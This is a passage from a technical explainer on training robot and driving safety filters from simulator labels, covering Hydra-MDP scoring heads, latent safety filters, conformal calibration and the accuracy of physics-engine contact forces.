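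*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with current methods. The teacher read the true positions of everything around it and had learned to drive among copies of itself. Several camera students were trained on the same 1.83 million images with the same computing budget, and their driving was scored from 0 to 1. A student that detected objects first and passed them to the teacher's policy scored 0.361. A student trained to match the teacher's action probabilities scored 0.434, or 0.574 if it also had to treat scenes as similar when the teacher did. A control model trained in the same way, but on true positions instead of images, scored 0.645, compared with the teacher's 0.647. The matching itself therefore lost almost nothing, and the remaining gap came from using images, including a change from real to rendered ones.

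Reconstruction works better as an additional training task. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground without cameras. The teacher received the terrain's shape, the contacts and the friction, while the student received only a recent history of joint and body-motion readings. The joint readings contain some information about contact because they show when a foot stops early after hitting something. A decoder, a network that translates internal numbers back into physical quantities, could recover information about terrain and contact from the student's internal memory.

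In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues trained the decoder together with the student. Their student also received a map of terrain heights, which they deliberately corrupted in simulation. They trained it to match the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true heights and privileged variables, such as contact forces and friction, from the same internal memory. The controller acts on that memory directly, so errors in the reconstruction don't affect its actions.

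The same addition would suit a world model. A decoder that predicts the force on the bottle from the latent state $z$ penalises the encoder for discarding information about that force. It also lets an engineer check which variables $z$ contains. The harm label can help train the encoder too. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, letting the safety training adjust the image encoder reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but a world model trained on the old encoder no longer worked with the new one.

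### Hydra-MDP: one head per score

In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a large set of such reporters for driving. The system chooses the car's path from a fixed vocabulary of 4,096 or 8,192 typical trajectories, which Li and colleagues made by sampling 700,000 four-second trajectories from recorded drives and grouping them.

Before training, a program simulates every trajectory from the vocabulary in every training scene. With 8,192 trajectories and about 103,000 scenes, that comes to nearly 850 million short drives. The program scores each drive on comfort, progress, and whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area and keeps enough time to collision. A later section examines what "at fault" covers.

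The network receives camera images and laser scans, and has a separate output, or head, for each score. If $\hat{S}_i^m$ is the simulated score of trajectory $i$ on measure $m$ and $S_i^m$ the head's prediction, the loss is binary cross-entropy summed over all of them:

$$L = -\sum_{m,i}\left[\hat{S}_i^m \log S_i^m + (1-\hat{S}_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\right].$$

By the result above, the collision head should converge to the expected collision score of a trajectory given the sensor data. Another head learns which trajectories resemble the human driver's. At each moment, the system combines the heads' outputs and follows the trajectory with the best total.

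The "simulator" here is much simpler than a physics engine. It replays recorded traffic, using the dataset's annotations for the position of every object, and moves only the system's own car. Other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever that car does, so if it cuts in front of a driver who would have braked, the replay still registers a collision. The privileged state is mainly the true positions of everything nearby and where each object went over the next four seconds.

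Li and colleagues evaluated the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays traffic in the same way and scores the chosen trajectory out of 100. With 8,192 trajectories, imitation alone scored 80.9, and adding the simulated scores raised this to 83.0. Tuning the weight given to each head added another 2.7 points, more than the heads themselves had. Adding a head for progress raised the score to 86.5, and a version with three larger image encoders reached 91.0.

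Li and colleagues also found that, with the smaller vocabulary, the learned heads improved imitation by 2.9 points, while detecting objects and then checking the trajectories against them by rule improved it by only 0.2. When a single head learned the overall score, the result was 80.2, slightly worse than using no simulated scores. They attribute this to the overall score's irregular distribution.

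### Where its successors stand

Several later systems keep the simulated scores but use them differently. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adjusts Hydra-MDP's weights during driving to make its choices less uncertain. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses the simulated scores to pick out good trajectories for the network to imitate. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses good simulated trajectories as targets and also trains heads with binary cross-entropy to score the candidates. Its system, DriveSTA, has the highest score of those below.

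| System | Date | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP, three encoders | 2024 | 91.0 |
| Centaur | 2025 | 92.6 |
| Drive-JEPA | January 2026 | 93.7 |
| Recorded human drivers | | 94.8 |
| TerraTransfer++ | October 2026 | 95.5 |
| DriveSTA, expanded training data | November 2026 | 95.6 |

The best systems now score above the recorded human drivers because they make more progress, not because they are safer. The humans have perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and lose points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.5. DriveSTA scores 93.4 on progress, but 99.3 on collisions and 97.4 on time to collision. TerraTransfer++ scores 92.2 on time to collision, close to the 93.2 of the teacher it learned from.

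Rao and colleagues also measured how much the scoring heads' choices lowered their system's score. In a version without the later refinement step, the best of the 64 candidates in each scene averaged 99.75, but the one the heads chose averaged 94.76. A nearly perfect path was almost always available, and the reporter often failed to pick it. The heads also chose better among the kind of trajectories they had trained on, whether first-draft or refined.

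In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that separate heads never train the driving decision itself. They merged the human and simulated signals into one target distribution over trajectories, trained further on pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories, and scored 90.0 with a small image encoder. This may be a better way to train a driver, but it removes the harm reporter. Probabilities over trajectories must sum to 1 even when every trajectory ends in a crash, whereas separate collision heads can give them all a bad score. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) instead trains a nine-head scorer on top of a frozen planner, so the same design can be attached to different planners.

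Simulating every candidate is also slow. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses Hydra-MDP but switches off the simulated scores on a larger dataset because computing them would take too long.

### Latent state against true state

NAVSIM scores depend on the quality of both the reporter and the candidates. Nakamura and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their toy car and its single obstacle. The problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, so they knew for every position and heading whether the car could still avoid a collision.

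Two safety filters were trained with the same method. The privileged filter received the car's true position and heading and used the exact equations of motion. The latent filter received a small image and the heading, and used a world model learned from the 2,000 automatically labelled drives.

| | Privileged filter | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states judged safe (share of all states) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
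| Safe states judged unsafe (share of all states) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Kept the car safe, out of 250 avoidable starts | 246 | 240 |

The two filters have nearly equal F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, but they differ in the errors they make. Of the roughly 22 per cent of states that are truly unsafe, the privileged filter missed 5 per cent and the latent filter 1.4 per cent, but the latent filter raised more than twice as many false alarms. Although it missed fewer unsafe states, the latent filter kept the car safe from slightly fewer starting points, because recognising danger and steering out of it are separate skills.

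This is good evidence that labels from privileged state can train a nearly equivalent reporter on images, but the case is an easy one. The obstacle never moves, the speed is fixed and the filter is given the heading, so the image only has to show where the car is. Each observation then corresponds to essentially one state, and the conditional average is the right label. The evidence doesn't cover cases like the bottle behind the box, where the image may carry no trace of the hidden variable.

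The latent filter also depended on the data used to train its world model. When Nakamura and colleagues retrained the model on drives that only went straight or turned left, the filter marked states as unsafe even when the car could have escaped by turning right.

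## What can a reporter not learn when the hidden variable leaves no trace?

A reporter learns to predict the average label over situations that look alike to it. So if a hidden variable leaves no trace in the sensor data, the reporter gives the same answer regardless of the variable's value.

### A bottle that may be full

Suppose a robot is about to tip an opaque bottle over a table. The bottle is either full, in which case it will spill, or empty, and nothing the robot senses beforehand depends on which. In the simulator, half the bottles are full. Even though every label is correct, the best possible reporter outputs a 0.5 probability of a spill before every pour.

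If the robot moves to a kitchen where 5 per cent of the bottles are full, the reporter still outputs 0.5. A safety filter that refuses any pour with a predicted spill probability of 0.5 or more refuses all of them, and 95 refusals in 100 are needless. In another kitchen, 95 per cent of the bottles are full. A filter that allows pours with probabilities up to 0.6 allows every pour there, and 95 in 100 spill. The physics is the same in both kitchens and in the simulator. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) describes this kind of shift, in which a hidden variable changes the observed statistics between training and use while the mechanics stay fixed.

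An engineer who knows the new rate can correct the output to 0.05 or 0.95, but the output still won't distinguish full bottles from empty ones. Any filter that relies on the reporter must therefore block pours from full and empty bottles at the same rate. To stop 90 per cent of the spills, it has to block 90 per cent of the harmless pours as well.

### Measuring how much an image reveals

Most real cases lie somewhere between a full view and no trace at all. Kim and colleagues, whose wax experiment appeared earlier, measured where a case lies with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label $Y$ from seeing the observation $X$:

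$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits when the harm rate is $p$. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once the observation is known. If half the opaque bottles are full, the entropy is 1 bit both before and after the robot looks, so the mutual information is zero. With clear glass, looking reduces the entropy to zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Dividing the mutual information by $H(Y)$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

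Nobody knows the true probability of harm for each image, so $H(Y \mid X)$ has to be estimated. Kim and colleagues froze the world model's image encoder and trained a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs into a probability. They adjusted the probe's confidence on a second set of runs and measured its cross-entropy loss on a third. On average that loss can't be lower than $H(Y \mid X)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A low bound could mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder discarded it, or that the encoder kept it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

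Normalised mutual information is still more informative than accuracy. In a simulated test, most of the moments were safe, so a probe could be right often without learning much. The probe on camera images was right 86 per cent of the time, but its normalised mutual information was only 0.18. On infrared images, the figures were 98 per cent and 0.91.

### Wax on a hotplate

In that simulated test, a vehicle crossed a circular hot plate. The simulator tracked the vehicle's heat on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label rule counted anything above 0.8 as harm. In the camera images, the vehicle looked burnt only after it had left the plate. When the vehicle started at rest on the plate, a filter trained on these images kept it there, and it overheated. Kim and colleagues explain that the world model could detect harm only once the vehicle was off the plate, so the filter learned never to let it leave.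 A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

The two experiments on a real arm took the privileged signal from extra sensors, using an infrared camera for the wax and touch sensing for a later task with rice. The learning problem is the same as with simulator state, because the signal is available in training but not from the ordinary camera.

In the wax experiment, a person raised and lowered the pan over the hotplate in 180 recorded runs. A program marked a moment as unsafe when the wax region's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. All three filters learned from these labels. Two were the camera-only filter and the filter with both cameras, described earlier. The third received only ordinary camera images, but during training its world model had to reconstruct both the ordinary and infrared images. In each test, a simple controller held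 the pan on the hotplate, and the filter had to lift it in time.

| | Camera only | Camera, trained to reconstruct infrared | Camera and infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the pan, out of 20 trials | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalised mutual information of the input | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Moments wrongly judged unsafe | 13.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% |

Reconstructing infrared images greatly changed the robot's behaviour, but it added no information to the robot's input, since an encoder can only preserve or lose what is in the image. The drop from 0.22 to 0.15 probably means little, because each estimate comes from only four test runs.

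The improvement came from learning what actions do. The camera-only world model correctly predicted how a rising pan would look, but it also predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. The filter often intervened early enough but then failed to lift the pan. The model trained on infrared reconstruction learned that lifting keeps the wax safe, which is true at any temperature, so the robot could do the right thing without knowing how hot the wax was.

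The filter with both cameras intervened just before the limit, whereas the third filter intervened over a wide range of temperatures, mostly too early. This poor timing matters little if the robot only has to lift a pan, but it matters more for a harm reporter, whose only function is to report whether the wax is overheating. Even for the reporter, the extra training signal removed about two fifths of the false alarms. The latent state summarises several recent moments, and their sequence can hold clues that a single image lacks.

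### Rice in an opaque bottle

The second experiment is close to the worked case. A robot held an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and a learned policy proposed movements about a second at a time. The world model predicted what would follow, and a reporter estimated the probability of a spill at each predicted moment. If the highest probability reached a threshold, the filter held the arm still. One version used only the camera and the arm's position, while the other also used touch sensing, which can register the load in the gripper.

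Kim and colleagues call the difficulty a prediction gap, because the harm is obvious once it happens but the camera gives little warning of it. Their reporter's raw predictions were badly overconfident. They took 50 movements that had caused a spill and ranked them by the probability the reporter had given beforehand. The sixth lowest probability was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. With the camera alone, then, the reporter had put the risk at about 2 per cent or less in six of the 50 spills.

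Those two numbers became the filters' thresholds, by a method called conformal calibration. If the next spill is drawn from the same source as the 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the sixth lowest of the 50 is at most 6 in 51, just under 12 per cent. This guarantee holds however good or poor the reporter is, but with a poor reporter the filter has to refuse more harmless pours to meet it.

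| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the predicted probability of a spill | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Pours allowed from filled bottles | 14% | 14% |
| Pours allowed from empty bottles | 18% | 60% |

The two filters were equally safe, and both came close to the 12 per cent target. A filter that ignored its sensors and refused 86 per cent of pours at random would have allowed 14 per cent in both rows. Both filters did better than this on the empty bottles, the camera-only filter by four percentage points and the filter with touch by 46. Calibration made the camera-only filter reflect its uncertainty accurately, but as a result it refused almost everything.

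The guarantee fixes the miss rate among pours that would spill, so it holds however common those pours are, but it doesn't cap the number of spills. In the kitchen where 5 per cent of bottles are full, the camera-only filter would allow fewer than one spill per 100 pours and refuse about 78 harmless ones, compared with 38 for the filter with touch. In the kitchen where 95 per cent are full, either filter would allow about 13 spills per 100 pours.

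The guarantee also covers only the score that was ranked. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) calibrated a measure of how closely the current situation resembles an image of something the user wants to avoid, again using only examples of failure. They then applied the same threshold to a learned value for future harm, assuming its errors are small.

### Three places to put the labels

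In the rice task, the camera barely recorded the hidden variable. A world model can also lose a variable that the camera recorded well, because it learns to predict its own future latent states and may discard information that doesn't help it do so. Labels can repair this second loss, depending on where they enter the training.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three ways to use the labels: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to provide an extra target while the world model trains, or to train a separate encoder that reads the same observations and leaves the world model unchanged.

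The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. Each episode had a block in a random place. The block was visible to the camera but did not appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The simulator labelled an action harmful if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes or the braking that followed. About 17 per cent of the recorded actions were harmful.

To measure how much caution each latent state forces on a filter, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose a cell contains 40 safe actions and one harmful one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the harmful action only by refusing the other 40. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells, which is also the smallest share that this kind of filter can refuse while accepting no recorded harm. The figure depends on the size of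 the cells, so it is useful for comparing designs but means little on its own.

They then calibrated an ordinary classifier for each design so that it missed 2 per cent of harmful actions, and let a planner steer the ball with each classifier as a filter.

| | Classifier on finished world model | Labels in world model training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
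| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Harmful actions accepted, where the block caused the harm | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder was clearly the best of the three filters. With it, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The other two filters allowed slightly fewer collisions, but mostly because they stopped the ball.

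The third row shows a weakness of conformal calibration. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of harmful actions overall, as intended. But the first accepted 15 per cent of those in which the block caused the harm, offset by a lower rate for those involving walls. An average guarantee can hold even when a filter misses most of one rare kind of harm. For the robot at the shelf, a filter could meet its target across all breakages and still miss nearly every breakage of a bottle hidden behind a box.

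Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was harmful in one and safe in the other. The block was in the images, but the classifier on the finished world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the separate encoder distinguished 86 per cent.

These results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier trained. A classifier given the true position of the block had all the information it needed, yet it refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder did. Including the labels in the world model's own training might work better if they had more weight than in the one setting tried here.

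### What labels can repair

Even a separate encoder can't recover information that was never in the observation. This problem is easy to check for in a simulator, where researchers can move only the hidden bottle, rerun the push, and compare the full sequences of images and joint readings. No amount of labelling will help if the sequences are identical, but better labels or a better encoder may help if they differ by more than the real sensors' noise.

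Attempts to replace touch with vision show both outcomes. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate the touch image a sensor would have produced, from only a camera and the arm's position. A real robot then used the generated images to sort golf balls from ping-pong balls. Success rose from 5 to 11 trials out of 15 with a camera on the wrist, close enough to show the ball's surface, but only from 4 to 5 with a camera in front of the robot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method makes faint visual cues easier to use but doesn't create missing ones.

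In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a student without touch learned to imitate a teacher that had it. Across four simulated tasks, the student succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 for the teacher and 61.5 for an ordinary camera policy. On three other tasks, the student gained little or nothing. When inserting an object into a hole, the camera policy and the student both succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and the teacher 85. When classifying objects by grasping them, the camera policy scored 48 per cent, the student 51 and the teacher 99. What touch detects in these tasks may leave no visual trace, but Yang and colleagues note that a fault in the training could produce the same result. The comparison of rerun scenes would help to distinguish these explanations.

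### When only caution or a new sensor will do

Caution is enough when the hidden variable can cause only limited damage. If the bottle always stands in the last 10 centimetres of the shelf, an arm that stops 10 centimetres from the end will never crush it, whether or not the robot detects it, but the arm can't use that part of the shelf.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) made this precise in *Latent Safety Filters*. The margin a filter needs depends partly on how much true safety can vary among situations that share the same latent state. The margin stays finite if the hidden part of the system settles down by itself, or if its effect on safety has a limit. If the hidden part can grow without limit, leaves no trace and keeps making the system less safe, no margin is large enough.

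Their example is a cart that balances a pole on a short track, with an encoder that passes on only the pole's angle and rotation speed. In two simulated runs, the pole started in the same position but the cart started at different positions and speeds. The latent states were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9. The pole's motion didn't depend on where the cart was, so discarding the cart's position didn't make the world model less accurate, and an engineer watching for prediction errors would have seen none.

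The cart needs an encoder that retains its position, but the opaque bottle needs another sensor, and the best one may be quite unlike the one it supplements. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) used microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles approaching blind junctions. They distinguish the information that sound carries about a hidden vehicle from the information that only vision carries. Training with a camera as teacher can help a model extract more of the first, but can't supply the second once the view is blocked. Their system treated the sound of a vehicle with none in view as evidence of a hidden one, and warned of it an average of 1.7 seconds before it came into sight. However, the car with the microphones was parked, and Xu and Sankar name the noise of a moving car as the main obstacle to using the system on the road.

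A robot can sometimes get the missing information from its existing sensors by acting differently. If it lifts the opaque bottle a centimetre before tipping it, the motors work harder when the bottle is full, and the joint readings may show the difference. The label rule stays the same, but the reporter's observations would then differ between full and empty bottles.

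## Are the simulator's own forces and collisions correct?

The label rule assumes the physics engine's numbers are correct. Engines compute motion well enough to train robots that walk and grasp, but contact forces, the only input to the 20-newton rule, are less dependable.

### From overlap to force

At each step, the engine first looks for bodies that touch or nearly touch. For each pair, it computes a signed distance, which is negative if the bodies overlap, and a point on each surface where the contact force will act. The standard algorithm handles only convex shapes, so engineers often wrap an object in a convex hull or split it into convex pieces. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of eight methods for placing contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. The engine can't correct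 these errors when it goes on to compute the contact forces.

That stage solves for the forces. Take a single contact. Let $v_f$ be the speed at which the two surfaces would separate if no contact force acted, which is negative if they are closing, and let $m$ be the moving mass. A force $f$ acting for one time step $\Delta t$ changes the speed to

$$v^+ = v_f + \frac{f\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

A rigid contact law requires that $f \ge 0$, $v^+ \ge 0$ and $f v^+ = 0$, where $f$ is the normal force between two surfaces and $v^+$ is their separation velocity after the force acts. This means that surfaces can push but not pull, they can't move further into each other, and the force is zero if they separate. Friction adds a sideways force of at most $\mu f$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient.

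When there are many contacts, each force affects the others, and the exact forces are hard to compute quickly. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the shortcuts that engines take. Bullet and PhysX use a simplified friction limit that favours certain directions, and in a test of this shortcut, a cube launched straight ahead drifted sideways. MuJoCo and Drake avoid that error, but they let a sliding body exert force across a gap of about $\Delta t\,\mu\,v$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $v$ is the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of half a metre per second, the gap is 0.4 millimetres. If a box slides past the bottle with less clearance than that, the simulator can record a contact even though the two never touched.

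MuJoCo and Drake also make contacts slightly soft, so that the force depends on how far the bodies overlap. According to *Lodos* (2026), without this softening they would compute the forces within the friction limits that leave the bodies with the least kinetic energy. Softness is a real property of materials, and Drake sets it in a fairly physical way. But Le Lidec and colleagues, who work on competing software, argue that MuJoCo's default softness has no physical justification and only makes the equations easier to solve.

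These compromises made sense for the engines' original uses. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), Bullet and PhysX began mainly in animation and games, where motion had to look plausible. Harm labels, however, depend on hidden state that players never saw.

### One tap, several peak forces

Suppose the bottle already stands against the back wall, and a 400-gram cereal box slides into it at 20 centimetres per second. Treat the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$ that loses no energy. At the deepest point, all of the box's kinetic energy is in the spring, so $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, and the peak force is

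$$F = kx = v\sqrt{km}.$$

| Contact stiffness | Peak force | Duration of contact | Deepest overlap | Label under the 20-newton rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 N/m | 12.6 N | 20 ms | 1.3 mm | 0 |
| 40,000 N/m | 25.3 N | 10 ms | 0.6 mm | 1 |
| 1,000,000 N/m | 126 N | 2 ms | 0.13 mm | 1 |

In every row the box bounces back at 20 centimetres per second. The contact fits between two frames of an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera, so the three videos would look alike. But the peak force varies by a factor of ten, and the label changes.

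A collision flag can depend on the same setting. Abuelsamen describes a simulated touch sensor whose flag switches on when the overlap exceeds 0.5 millimetres. This sensor would register the tap in the first two rows but miss it in the third, where the contact is stiffest and the force is greatest. The force rule would detect that third tap but miss the softest one, which the flag detects.

Under a perfectly rigid law, the reported force depends on the time step instead of a stiffness setting. If the box stops dead, the engine removes all its momentum, 0.08 newton-seconds, in one step, so the reported force is $mv/\Delta t$. With a step of 1/120 of a second, which Abuelsamen gives for a standard robot-hand task in the simulator Isaac Gym, the force is 9.6 newtons. With the 1-millisecond step that Le Lidec and colleagues used for most of their tests, it is 80 newtons. The label changes from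 0 to 1 as the step drops below 4 milliseconds. A program that saved the force only every tenth of a second might miss the tap.

The impulse, meaning force multiplied by time, is 0.08 newton-seconds at every step size. A rule about impulse would therefore give the same label each time, and NVIDIA's contact record already includes the impulse. (Whether impulse or force is a good measure of damage is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

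Steady pressure is also easier to label accurately than a tap. If the arm keeps pressing on the box, the contact force has to balance the arm's push, whatever the contact stiffness. The 26-newton figure in the original example is fairly reliable if it comes from steady pressing, but not if it includes a spike from the first touch.

Engineers can easily check for this problem by rerunning the saved pushes with half the time step and twice the stiffness, and counting how many labels change. If a push counts as harmful under half of the plausible settings, 0.5 is a more accurate training label than 0 or 1.

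### Forces that the motion does not determine

Even the exact rigid law may allow many different sets of forces. Suppose a crate that weighs 40 newtons stands on its four corners. The corner forces must add up to 40 newtons and balance about two horizontal axes, which gives three equations for four unknowns. The crate stays still if each corner carries 10 newtons, and also if two opposite corners carry 20 each and the others carry nothing. A rule about the total load therefore gives one answer, but a rule about a glass tile under one corner could give different answers, because the load on the tile could be almost anything from 0 to 20 newtons.

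For a wedged bottle, even the total force is uncertain. Suppose the arm pushes a heavier crate, weighing 60 newtons, against the bottle and then lets go. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the shelf can hold the crate in place against a force of up to 30 newtons. The crate could therefore be pressing on the bottle with any force from zero to 30 newtons without anything moving. The 20-newton limit falls within that range, so the force could be above or below it.

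The solution an engine reports depends on its solver. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube resting on a plane and pulled by a gradually increasing force. Solvers that handle one contact at a time, a common default in engines such as Bullet and PhysX, produced sideways forces that "stretched" the cube before it began to slide. These forces had no effect on the motion, and a force sensor might never detect them. Bullet's solver can also return an unfinished answer when it reaches its maximum number of iterations, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

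Le Lidec and colleagues would prefer engines to report the smallest set of forces that explains the motion. That removes the spurious stretching, but it may be wrong for the wedged bottle. The smallest solution for the bottle is zero pressure, whereas a real crate that someone has shoved into place can stay jammed, with the cardboard and glass slightly compressed. A soft contact model can represent that compression, which a rigid model can't, and it gives a unique force, but that force depends on the stiffness the engineer chose.

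### Simulated forces against other engines and real sensors

Recent comparisons show that these differences are sometimes very large. *GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new simulator, tested a gripper that lifts an object and holds it still. The fingers' upward force should then equal the object's weight. MuJoCo held the object with both of the integration methods tested, which are the formulas that advance the motion from one step to the next. With one method the force stayed close to the weight, but with the other it oscillated so much that the average error was more than 40,000 times larger. Checking only whether the object stayed in the gripper would have missed the fault, and a force rule would have recorded harm in an uneventful grasp.

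*A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) compared its own contact solver with MuJoCo by pushing a small sphere into an 800-gram block. The results matched while the block stuck to the ground. Once it slid, MuJoCo's forces fluctuated and pushed the block slightly off course. In MuJoCo, after a slanting impact lifted the block, it repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy with no physical source. Both comparisons come from developers of rival software, who had reason to look for cases where MuJoCo does badly.

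MuJoCo's own developers found the opposite in an older test that Abuelsamen cites. They closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the largest time step at which the hand could still hold it in each of four engines. The limits differed by a factor of 500, and MuJoCo's was the largest. The developers acknowledged that better tuning might have helped the other engines. Knowing which simulator a team used no longer helps much, because Isaac Lab can run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and the two make different contact errors. A dataset of force labels should therefore come with the engine, solver, time step and contact settings that produced it.

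Only measurements from a force sensor can show which engine is closest to reality. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent the same three-tap command to a robot finger in MuJoCo and to the real finger, with the same starting position and controller settings. The real finger tapped a flat surface fitted with a force sensor. The simulated and measured forces differed by 5.3 newtons (root mean square). An error of that size could change the label of any push between about 15 and 25 newtons. The comparison covers one finger and one sequence of taps. Cha and colleagues list contact modelling, flexible hardware and motor response as possible causes of the difference, but don't separate their effects.

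One study replaced simulated forces with measured ones. An operator wore a force sensor on a fingertip and pressed it against the robot's fingers, collecting 25,000 samples per finger between 0 and 20 newtons. A network then learned to estimate the force from the joint readings, with an average error of 0.25 newtons. The error on new recordings is probably higher, because neighbouring moments from one recording could appear in both the training and test data. In a box-carrying test, the robot used the estimates to loosen its grip when a finger pressed too hard, and the number of undamaged boxes rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. Forces can be measured this way when a sensor fits between the robot and the object, but this would be much harder for a bottle behind a box.

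### CLASH: replacing the collision step

Another option is to keep the simulator and correct the part that is wrong. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced MuJoCo's collision step with a small neural network. The researchers first trained the network on 100,000 simulated collisions that varied widely in speed, impact point, friction and damping. They then had a real robot arm strike 3D-printed blocks while 16 motion-capture cameras recorded the results.

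Ten real impacts were enough to adapt the network. The researchers first kept its weights fixed and searched for the friction and damping values that best reproduced the impacts, then adjusted the weights in ten small steps. In the finished simulator, the network computes the result of each collision between the blocks and MuJoCo computes everything else.

The table gives the share of real test impacts for which each method predicted the resulting motion to within 10 per cent. The researchers also tuned MuJoCo's settings to the real data, so the table doesn't show how it performs with its defaults.

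| | Half-cylinder | Square block | Triangular block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, tuned | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Network trained on real impacts only | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| Network trained on simulated, then real impacts | 76% | 55% | 54% |

The second row shows that MuJoCo's collisions contain useful physics, since a network without them did worse than MuJoCo. But after tuning friction and damping, a third to a half of the impacts were still outside the 10 per cent margin. The learned step helped most with the half-cylinder and only slightly with the other shapes.

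Better simulated collisions improved the real robot's behaviour. When a program used the simulator to plan a single strike, the block's distance from its target fell by 26 to 35 per cent, to less than 2 centimetres. Its final angle was hardly better for the square block and slightly worse for the triangle. He and colleagues attribute this to poor modelling of friction against twisting. A policy trained in the improved simulator to push the half-cylinder along a route with repeated strikes completed 18 of 30 runs, compared with 7 of 30 after training in ordinary MuJoCo.

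The network's most important limit for harm labels is that it predicts velocities, not forces. It could improve a label for whether a struck bottle slides off the shelf, but not one that depends on the 20-newton rule. Motion-capture cameras can measure a block's speed before and after a collision, which gives the impulse if the mass is known and other forces are small, but they can't measure how the force changed during the collision. Each pair of shapes also needs its own network, which is practical for a few blocks but not for a kitchen.

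### The wheelchair that could not tip

Contact is only one source of force errors. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid robot in Isaac Lab to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. They then replayed the simulated movements on a real robot, which lifted a 15-kilogram medical mannequin. The real joints followed the commanded positions with a small lag, but their torques (turning forces) differed substantially from the simulated ones.

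Miller and colleagues trace the difference to the controller. In simulation, each motor followed a simple formula based on the gap between the commanded and actual joint angles. The real robot used a more complicated controller whose exact equations they did not know. The mismatch grew with speed, so they replayed the movements at a third of the training rate.

This matters for steady pressing, which contact stiffness hardly affects. Suppose the bottle stops the arm 1 centimetre short of its commanded position. A controller that pushes with 2,600 newtons per metre of error presses with 26 newtons, and one that pushes with 1,500 newtons per metre presses with 15. The arm stops in the same place either way, but only the first controller exceeds the 20-newton limit. If the simulator uses the first controller and the robot uses the second, the simulated label will be wrong even with a perfect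 contact solver.

A different kind of error came from the wheelchair, which the simulation held fixed in place. The robot learned to push hard against it to help position the person, which would have tipped a real wheelchair over. The simulated chair never moved, so any label rule for tipping would have returned 0 every time, and the contact forces on the chair were the only sign of the danger.

Miller and colleagues solved the problem by enlarging the wheelchair's collision shape. The simulated robot then had to keep further away, which stopped the real robot from touching the real chair. This was a sensible way to train a safer policy, but the enlarged shape would produce bad labels for a harm reporter because, like the convex hull around the wine bottle, it would make the simulator register contact across a visible gap. An engineer who needs both a safer policy and good labels can train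 the policy with the enlarged shape and compute the labels with the true one, on a chair that is free to tip.

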